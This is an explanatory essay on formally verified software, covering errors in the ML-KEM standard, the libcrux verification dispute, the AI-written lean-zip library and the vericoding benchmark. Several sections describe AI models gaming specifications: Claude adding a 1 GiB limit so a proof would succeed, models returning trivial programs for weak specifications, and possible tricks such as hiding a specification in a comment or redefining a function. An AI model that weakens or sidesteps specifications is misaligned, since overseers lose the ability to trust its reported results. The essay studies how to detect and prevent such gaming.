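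| Mistake in the transcription | Official test vectors | Proof that decryption works | Proof that an eavesdropper learns nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,664 in Decompress | Caught | Caught | Missed |
| Rows and columns of the random matrix swapped throughout | Caught | Missed | Missed |
| Too few random bytes, one polynomial in 10⁶⁰ | Missed | Missed | Missed |

The wrong constant doesn't break the security proof because the mask that hides a bit works equally well whichever number represents the bit. The second row concerns the polynomials that both computers generate from a shared seed and arrange in a square. If the specification swaps rows and columns everywhere, the resulting algorithm is just as secure and decrypts just as well, but it doesn't work with other implementations of ML-KEM. A security proof is therefore poor evidence that somebody copied the standard correctly.

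Developers can also compare independent programs. Symbolic Software's *Crucible* tests 15 implementations, including libcrux, and labels each test with a type of bug and a section of the standard. In *Cross checking post quantum KEM*, bshastry reports about 181 million runs without a disagreement among the libraries tested, though several of them descend from the same reference code and could share its mistakes. Like the test vectors, these comparisons work by running programs, so they can't reveal an error in a specification that nobody runs.

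### When the standard is wrong

The first draft of FIPS 203, NIST's standard for ML-KEM, changed the order of the matrix indices from Kyber, the algorithm that became ML-KEM. An exact transcription of the draft would have reproduced this mistake. According to a comment in the source code of the Go programming language, NIST had signalled that the change was unintentional and that it would restore the original order, so Go's programmers ignored the draft on this point.

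atsec's *PQC*, from a security testing company, reports several more issues in the drafts of FIPS 203 and FIPS 204. The company and NIST found them by comparing their programs' results. NIST also received more than 90 pages of comments on draft FIPS 203 from 42 commenters, according to Moody (2024), in *Updates for FIPS 203*.

Some errors remained in the final texts. In *FIPS 204 errata*, Moody, a NIST mathematician, passes on a report that FIPS 204's explanation of the NTT applies the polynomial w twice. The text defines each output as w(ζ_j), then defines ζ_j as w applied to a power of ζ, when it should be just the power. A proof assistant would accept a literal transcription, since w of a number is again a number, but a theorem like Microsoft's, which connects the NTT with polynomial multiplication, would not hold for it. Moody says that NIST may not reopen FIPS 204 for revisions for five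 years, so until then the correction is in a separate list. NIST's page for FIPS 203 has had a similar notice since November 2025.

Ordinary comparison of programs and public review, rather than formalisation, revealed the errors in the draft. Apple's account contains the closest example of formal work exposing a published mistake. The mistake was in a third party's proof, which Apple repaired for the parameter values its own code uses.

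### The dispute over libcrux

Cryspen advertised libcrux as formally verified and as offering "the highest level of assurance", a phrase that Symbolic Software's *On the Promises of ‘High-Assurance’ Cryptography* (2026) quotes critically. GitLab's *libcrux incorrectly calculates on aarch64* (2025) had already described a bug in a routine that the proofs did not cover. The routine replaced an instruction missing from some Arm processors, but it passed the wrong arguments. This corrupted the SHA-3 hashes that ML-KEM and ML-DSA depend on, producing wrong shared secrets and invalid signatures.

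The defects that have dominated the argument fall into different groups:

| Defect | Where it was | Could the running code go wrong? |
|---|---|---|
| Arm replacement routine | Unverified, specific to a platform | Yes |
| A message counter in hpke-rs, a related library, returns to zero after 2³² messages and reuses one-time values | Unverified | Yes |
| Missing check for an all-zero secret in an older key-exchange method | Unverified | Yes |
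| Rounding constant in Decompress | Specification | No |
| Missing NTT⁻¹ | Specification | No |
| Lemma that 12-bit numbers fit in one bit | Proof | No |

In *Verification Theatre* (2026), Kobeissi, the founder of Symbolic Software, counts 13 defects, nine in unverified code and four in specifications and proofs. One of those four is a wrong specification of multiplication that undermines proofs about ML-DSA. He argues that Cryspen didn't make clear where the verified part ended.

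Bhargavan (2026) replied for Cryspen, where he is chief research scientist, in *The strengths and limits of formal verification*. He accepted responsibility for the Arm defect and explained that the modern Arm machines he tested on never ran the replacement routine. He wrote that verified libraries still have bugs, mostly in the unverified code around the proofs, and that Cryspen documents which parts are verified. Libcrux was a young library in pre-release. He also wrote that "no bugs have been found in the verified code" and invited people to look for some. Symbolic Software published its three findings the same day.

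Those findings cast doubt on the reply. F\* lets developers "admit" a module, which means accepting its proofs without checking them. Libcrux's build admitted the module connecting the code to the faulty encryption specification. By default it also admitted modules it classed as slow, including the one with the false lemma, and Symbolic Software found no automated run that switched the checking on. Yet libcrux's status file listed both modules as fully verified. Bhargavan's claim can be true if "verified code" excludes these modules, but then the status file was wrong about them. His statement that every change to the repository must reverify all the code is also hard to reconcile with the build settings.

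An honest attempt to complete Cryspen's proofs would have failed and exposed the error, because the code was right and the definition was wrong. Symbolic Software therefore goes too far in the other direction when it writes that completed proofs would have shown the code correct against the wrong definition. These mistakes lasted because nobody ran the proofs or the specification. A programmer or a language model trying to make the proof succeed could later trust the specification and change the correct code to match it, but Cryspen's test vectors should catch the change.

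The more dangerous case is a verified program that shares its specification's mistake. Bhargavan reports two possible examples from HACL\*, an older library with 245,000 lines of verified F\* code that Firefox and Linux use. Twice in nine years, his colleagues found errors in its specifications and had to change the code as well as the proofs, which suggests that the code had been proved to do the wrong thing. He gives no details. Two such errors in nine years is a good record for a library of that size, but others may have gone unnoticed.

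Symbolic Software also says that Cryspen blocked its account on the code-hosting site GitHub, closed its proposed fixes and later merged copies of them. The firm has its own ML-KEM implementation and sells security reviews, so it has an interest in the outcome, but anyone can check the wrong constant with a calculator. According to flyingpenguin's *RustSec Integrity Breach Hides Dangerous Crypto Flaw*, a blog post that sides strongly with Kobeissi, Bhargavan later told The Register that "we did not do great with these advisories".

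Kobeissi also compared libcrux with the verified parts of AWS's cryptographic library and found the same types of failure in both. The projects differed in how well the developers documented what they had proved and in whether they ran the proofs automatically. For SymCrypt, Microsoft generates that documentation from the Lean theorems. For each function, a web page shows the preconditions, the postconditions and whatever the proof still assumes, so nobody has to update a status file by hand.

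## lean-zip and the vericoding benchmark: who writes the specification

People wrote the faulty lines in libcrux's specification, and a competitor found them by reading the published standard. Language models now often write the specification, along with the code and the proof. They did most of the work on lean-zip, a file-compression library from early 2026.

According to de Moura (2026), in *When AI Writes the World’s Software, Who Verifies It?*, his colleague Kim Morrison had the language model Claude convert zlib, a widely used C compression library, to Lean with little guidance. De Moura is chief architect at the Lean FRO, which develops Lean. Claude first wrote a readable Lean version of the zlib format, including DEFLATE, its core compression method. After this version passed zlib's existing tests, Claude proved theorems about it. CC (2026), in *My Lean 4 Experience and the Future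 of Software*, counts about 660 sessions with Claude and 653 accepted changes to the code between 19 February and 22 April.

### The main theorem, term by term

De Moura singles out one theorem as the most important result. With shorter names, it reads:

```
theorem round_trip (d : ByteArray) (level : UInt8)
    (small : d.size < 2^30) :
  decompressSingle (compress d level) = .ok d
```

| Part | Meaning |
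|---|---|
| `d : ByteArray` | Any sequence of bytes |
| `level : UInt8` | The compression level, any whole number from 0 to 255 |
| `small : d.size < 2^30` | A precondition: the data must be smaller than 1 GiB (1,073,741,824 bytes) |
| `compress d level` | The compressed data (the function's full name is `ZlibEncode.compress`) |
| `decompressSingle (...)` | The result of decompressing it |
| `= .ok d` | Decompression succeeds and returns exactly the original bytes |

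The theorem covers only compressed data that lean-zip produced, but most files that a decompressor receives come from other programs.

It doesn't require the zlib format either. These two functions, which only copy their input, satisfy it:

```
def compress (data : ByteArray) (level : UInt8) :
    ByteArray := data
def decompressSingle (data : ByteArray) :
    Except String ByteArray := .ok data
```

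The compression function returns the data unchanged, and the decompression function reports success and returns whatever it received. The type `Except String ByteArray` means the result is either an error message or some bytes. Decompressing the compressed data therefore always gives `.ok data`, although the functions never compress anything and no zlib program could read their output.

A real library could satisfy the theorem and still fail in a less obvious way. Data in the zlib format ends with a checksum, a number computed from the contents that lets the recipient detect damage. If lean-zip made the same mistake in computing this number when compressing and decompressing, the round trip would still work, but other programs would reject its files.

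The theorem does rule out losing data, because if two different files had the same compressed form, the decompressor could not return both originals. Requiring the output to be shorter than the input would not fix the gap, because no program could meet that specification. There are 256ⁿ possible files of n bytes and only (256ⁿ − 1)/255 shorter files, so some files would have to share a compressed form.

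To require the format, somebody has to define it. Write valid(c, d) if the standard allows c as a compressed form of d. The specification would then be

valid(compress(d), d), for every d

valid(c, d) ⇒ decompress(c) = d, for every c and d

The round trip follows from these two lines, and the copying functions fail the first. Senjak (2018) did this kind of work for DEFLATE in his doctoral thesis, which formalises the published standard in Coq and proves that a compression algorithm and its decompressor are inverses. He describes the tested formalisation as the main contribution. A person would still have to compare the formalisation with the English text, as with ML-KEM.

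### What else supports lean-zip

Morrison's project also proves the same round trip for raw DEFLATE and for gzip, another format built on it. According to the April 2026 blog post *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, the proofs also cover checksums and Huffman coding, the part of DEFLATE that gives common symbols shorter codes. Theorems about these parts could answer some questions the main theorem leaves open.

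For the format as a whole, the best evidence is probably zlib's own test suite, which other people wrote before Claude started. The copying functions would fail any test that decompresses a file made by the C library. The tests cover a finite number of cases, so De Moura goes too far in writing that they confirmed "behavioral equivalence".

Users also have to call the function that the theorem covers. *lean-zip*, the project's README by Morrison (writing as kim-em), described the library in March 2026 as Lean bindings for the existing zlib and Zstandard libraries. Its examples call `Zlib.compress`, but the theorem is about `ZlibEncode.compress`, and building the library requires the C version of zlib. Someone who copies the examples therefore probably runs C code that the theorem doesn't cover.

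A smaller project had the same gap between a theorem and a format. ImperialViolet's *We have proof automation now* (2026) describes a decompressor in Lean for Zstandard, a newer format. One of its functions builds a table that the decompressor uses to turn bits into symbols. Each row of the table represents a state, and contains a symbol, the number of bits to read next and a starting number to add to them, which gives the next state. Language models proved in about 20 minutes that:

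- the table has the right number of rows
- each symbol has the right number of rows for its probability
- every row leads only to states that exist
- for each symbol that can occur and each state, exactly one of the symbol's rows leads to that state

Fast decompressors rely on these strong properties without checking them. But all four would still hold if two rows with different symbols were swapped. In the post's 16-row example, state 2 stands for B and state 3 for D. After a swap, a decompressor in state 3 would output B. The blogger also ran the three sample tables in the Zstandard standard as ordinary tests, which would very likely expose the mistake. The models had to change the code to make it easier to prove, so the tests were worth running again afterwards.

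### Where the 1 GiB limit came from

Public accounts of lean-zip don't record who wrote each theorem statement. De Moura writes that, in general, a designer states a property and the AI turns it into a formal statement, but he also says Claude chose the 1 GiB limit on its own. The limit has to do with fuel, a counter that restricts how many steps a function may take, which makes it easier to prove that the function finishes. Claude picked a size for which the proof went through. De Moura thinks a human engineer would probably have removed the limit.

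The limit does little harm, since most people compress smaller files and can see the limit in the statement. However, the model did the same thing as a developer who adds a `requires` clause to rescue a failing proof. It couldn't easily prove the theorem for all inputs, and it was free to claim less.

A later theorem in CC's talk, about raw DEFLATE, has no fixed limit. With shorter names again, and with `inflate` as the decompressor, it reads:

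```
theorem raw_round_trip (d : ByteArray) (level : UInt8)
    (limit : Nat) (fits : d.size < limit) :
  inflate (deflateRaw d level) limit = .ok d
```

The caller now chooses the largest output to accept, which protects against zip bombs, small files that expand until they exhaust the computer's memory. The theorem doesn't require the decompressor to enforce the limit, so a version that ignored it would also pass verification. The inequality is also strict, so a caller who sets the limit to the exact size of the original file has no guarantee of getting it back. CC's slide still explains the formula as covering "every input under 1 GiB", but that number no longer appears in the formula, so a reader who trusted the English would have the wrong precondition.

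### 105 million runs

*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an attempt to break lean-zip by fuzzing. The blogger gave a Claude agent a copy of the code without its theorems or documentation, so that it wouldn't give up on code it knew to be verified. The agent ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours, totaling 105,823,818 executions, and also wrote 48 files that imitated known attacks on zlib. It found no memory errors in the verified code but did find two defects elsewhere.

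One defect was in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that every compiled Lean program relies on. To create an array of n bytes, the runtime requests 24 + n bytes of memory. If n is 2⁶⁴ − 1, the sum overflows a 64-bit number and wraps round to 23, so the program then reads data into a space that is far too small. An attacker could trigger this with a 156-byte ZIP file that declares an enormous size for its contents. The defect affected every version of Lean 4 up to that point, and a fix was under way when the blogger wrote. Every Lean proof about a running program assumes that the runtime works, so the proofs could not have revealed this defect.

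The other defect was in lean-zip's archive parser, which reads the list of files in a ZIP archive and is not covered by any theorems. The parser requests whatever amount of memory the archive lists, so a tiny file can crash the program. The ordinary `unzip` program first checks that amount against the file's real size.

The blogger calls this crash a missing specification and compares it to the defects Csmith found in the unverified front end of CompCert. But a theorem like lean-zip's main one, applied to archives, would not have prevented it. The theorem would cover only archives that lean-zip had made, and lean-zip would never make a 156-byte archive with a stated size of exabytes. The parser needed a specification that covered all files, including malicious ones, such as one requiring that it never request more memory than the size of the file justifies.

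The clean result for the verified code is weak evidence for the theorem. The fuzzers were looking for crashes and memory errors, most of which Lean prevents in any program, verified or not. A fault in the compression would more likely produce wrong bytes than a crash. The C version of zlib could have been used to check the bytes, but the blogger had removed lean-zip's connection to it and doesn't report comparing the two.

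### A benchmark with fixed specifications

The vericoding benchmark separates writing the specification from writing the code and proof. In *A Benchmark for Vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) define "vericoding" as having a language model write code and a proof that the code meets a given formal specification. The benchmark has 12,504 specifications in Dafny, Verus and Lean, about half of them new or newly translated. After quality checks, the researchers used 10,868 in experiments.

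One task is to add two binary numbers stored as lists of digits, with the smallest digit first. The specification defines a function `str2int` that turns such a list into a number. The result must contain only zeros and ones, and must satisfy

str2int(result) = str2int(v1) + str2int(v2)

The model may write any program that achieves this. It may also add zeros at the end, since [1] and [1,0] both represent 1.

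In Dafny, 82% of the tasks were solved by at least one of nine models, compared with 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean. The best single model in each language solved 68%, 31% and 18%, respectively. These were 2025 models, and newer ones would probably do better.

The researchers also read a random sample of the successful solutions, five for each language and source of problems, or at most 125 in total. About 9% of the specifications were too weak, and another 15% were poor translations from another language. These percentages are rough because they represent around 11 and 19 specifications.

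The sample can't give an error rate for the whole benchmark, because every specification in it had a successful solution. Weak specifications are easier to satisfy, so they are probably overrepresented, and specifications that no program can meet never appear. The sample also has equal numbers of specifications from each source, although some sources have ten times as many problems as others.

Many of the weak Verus specifications were bad translations by a language model, while some of the weak Lean ones were already weak in the original source. Two of the sources were Verina and CLEVER, where Feng and Sergey later found that about 10% of the reference specifications were too weak. When a Dafny specification was weak, models sometimes returned a trivial program that satisfied it. Bursuc and colleagues point out that a faulty specification still defines a valid task, though not the intended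 one. Such tasks are fair for measuring how well models prove things, but a customer would get the wrong program.

The researchers also tried giving the models an English description of each Verina problem, but it made no significant difference. This isn't surprising, because the proof has to follow the formal specification even if the English contradicts it. The Dafny and Verus prompts also told the models to return only a list of code blocks, without explanations, which left no place to report a contradiction.

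### How to keep a specification fixed

To keep the model from changing the specification, Bursuc and colleagues let it return only text for marked gaps, which a script inserts into the original file. The script then searches the new text for known shortcuts, such as commands that switch off the proof checker, and runs the verifier. If either check fails, the model receives the error messages and tries again, up to five attempts in most tasks.

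This procedure blocks the simplest trick, replacing the postcondition with `ensures true`. The researchers also worried about a subtler one. Because some gaps come before the specification and others after it, a model could open a comment in one gap and close it in a later one. The verifier would then ignore the specification, even though the file still contained every word of it. None of the models did this.

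The trick shows why comparing text isn't enough. A comparison tool should check that the statement the verifier processed, and every definition it uses, match the ones that were set. If a model could redefine `str2int` to always return 0, the postcondition for adding binary numbers would look the same but mean 0 = 0 + 0. In the benchmark, this definition is in a part of the file that the model can't edit. The strictest check in the Lean Language Reference also starts from a statement that a person wrote in a trusted environment.

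| What goes wrong | Locked file | Comparison of statements and definitions | Person reviews each change |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model weakens the postcondition | Prevented | Caught | Probably caught |
| The model hides the specification in a comment | Missed | Caught | Easy to miss |
| The model changes a definition the statement uses | Prevented if the definition is locked too | Caught | Easy to miss |
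| The specification was too weak from the start | Missed | Missed | Missed unless the change affects it |
| The specification misreads the requirement | Missed | Missed | Missed unless the reviewer checks the requirement |

The first two methods protect the existing specification whether or not it is correct. They take little effort, so a team using language models has little reason not to use them. The cases in the last two rows need a different kind of check, such as testing whether the specification rejects wrong answers.

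lean-zip accepted about ten changes a day, while according to CC, AI agents working on evm-asm, a verified implementation of Ethereum's virtual machine, make 200 to 600. Nobody can read all of those carefully, but a comparison tool can pick out the few that affect a theorem's statement or its definitions. CC cites the paper Lean Atlas, which argues that 95% to 99% of proofs need no human review. CC naively converts this into 20 to 100 times less work, which is too optimistic because the remaining work is the part people find hard to judge.

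### Do two authors make different mistakes?

Separating the authors is meant to turn a misunderstanding into a failed proof. Suppose the author of the code misreads a requirement 10% of the time, and so does the author of the specification. A wrong program then verifies only if both make a compatible mistake:

P(both wrong in the same way) = P(code wrong) × P(specification wrong in the same way, given that the code is wrong)

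If the mistakes are independent, this is at most 1%. If the second author repeats the first one's mistake half the time, it is 5%, and separating the authors has removed only half of the errors.

In 1986, Knight and Leveson tested the assumption of independence on ordinary programs. Students at two universities separately wrote 27 versions of one program, and the researchers ran them all on a million inputs. Versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. People working separately can still find the same parts of a problem difficult.

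Language models make this worse. Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages*, cite evidence that even different models make correlated errors. Their example is a function that must return the largest position at which a number is smaller than the one before it, or −1 if there is none. For [6,0,1,2,3] the answer is 1. They asked the model Qwen3.6-Flash for 30 formal specifications of this function. Eight had the same fault of allowing −1 for every list, and only five were correct.

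A vote would therefore choose the faulty version. Asking the same model twice and accepting only matching answers would also do badly. The chance of getting the common faulty version both times is about (8/30)² = 7%, compared with (5/30)² = 3% for the correct one. Even if the two requests were independent, a match on one of these two versions would be wrong more often than right.

Dai and colleagues try to make the model's mistakes differ by having it write in two languages. They collect sample specifications from the model, cut them into pieces, and build two small languages from the pieces. Both languages can express all the samples, but a formula has a different structure in each, so the model can't just reword the same formula. It writes the specification separately in each language, and the system accepts the result only if a solver proves the two versions equivalent.

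Compared with the best alternative they tried, this raised the proportion of accepted specifications that were correct by 12.0% on one benchmark and 42.9% on a harder one. Accepted specifications that allowed all the known right answers also rejected more faulty programs, with 96.2% rejected on the harder benchmark compared with 78.3% for the best alternative. Using two languages was not enough by itself. When the researchers built each language from a different half of the samples, the common mistake in the example appeared in both, and one of the languages never produced the correct specification.

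When the English has two reasonable meanings, as "remove duplicates" does, the method can't help if the model chooses the same meaning in every language. But Dai and colleagues report a case in which a disagreement between the languages exposed an ambiguity in the task.

People who redo a formalisation for their own reasons also find errors. De Moura reports that a research group used a new tool called Veil to verify Rabia, a protocol that lets computers agree, and found an inconsistency in an earlier verification of the protocol that had gone unnoticed across two separate tools.

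### What one author can learn

De Moura makes the best argument against strict separation: tests can't catch an error if they share the code's wrong assumptions, whereas attempting a proof makes each assumption explicit. An author who can't complete a proof may discover that the specification needs revising, but strict separation would prevent the author from revising it, and the proof would fail.

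seL4 supports him, because its proof exposed many design errors in the abstract specification. If somebody had locked that specification on the first day, the team would have had to prove that the kernel matched a flawed design. Some of the tasks in the vericoding benchmark may be impossible for the same reason, and the researchers count each of them as the model's failure.

But if an author makes the same mistake in both the code and the specification, the proof succeeds and doesn't reveal it. When a proof fails, an author who controls both can also change whichever is easier to fix. Claude's 1 GiB limit is a mild example. De Moura writes that "the verification layer must be separate from the AI that generates the code", though he means the program that checks proofs. The same reasoning applies at least as strongly to the statement being proved, because no proof checker can tell whether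 it says what was intended.

De Moura has also tried giving the agents more freedom. *Lean for AI, AI for Lean* (de Moura, 2026) describes Radix, a small programming language that ten AI agents built in a weekend, with 52 theorems in about 7,400 lines of Lean. De Moura wrote none of the code. Several of the theorems state properties that language designers routinely want, such as that a program always gives the same result. An expert who already knows these properties could review the statements quickly, but that would help less with a payroll system, which has few such standard properties.

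In *Lean Squad* (Syme, 2026), AI agents go further and choose what to prove about existing software. The paper reports over 1,200 theorems about three real codebases, and genuine bugs in a drone autopilot. The agents had not written the code they were specifying, so when their idea of what the autopilot should do differed from what it did, the difference was visible. The number of theorems is much less informative than the bugs, because a theorem may only describe what the code already does.

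A team can keep most of the benefit of failed proofs without giving the model control of the specification. The model could change the code and the proof freely. Whenever it got stuck, it could propose a change to the specification, with the input or step that caused the trouble, and someone who knows the requirement would accept or refuse it. For lean-zip, Claude would have asked for a limit of 1 GiB, and Morrison could have decided whether to grant it or ask for a better proof.
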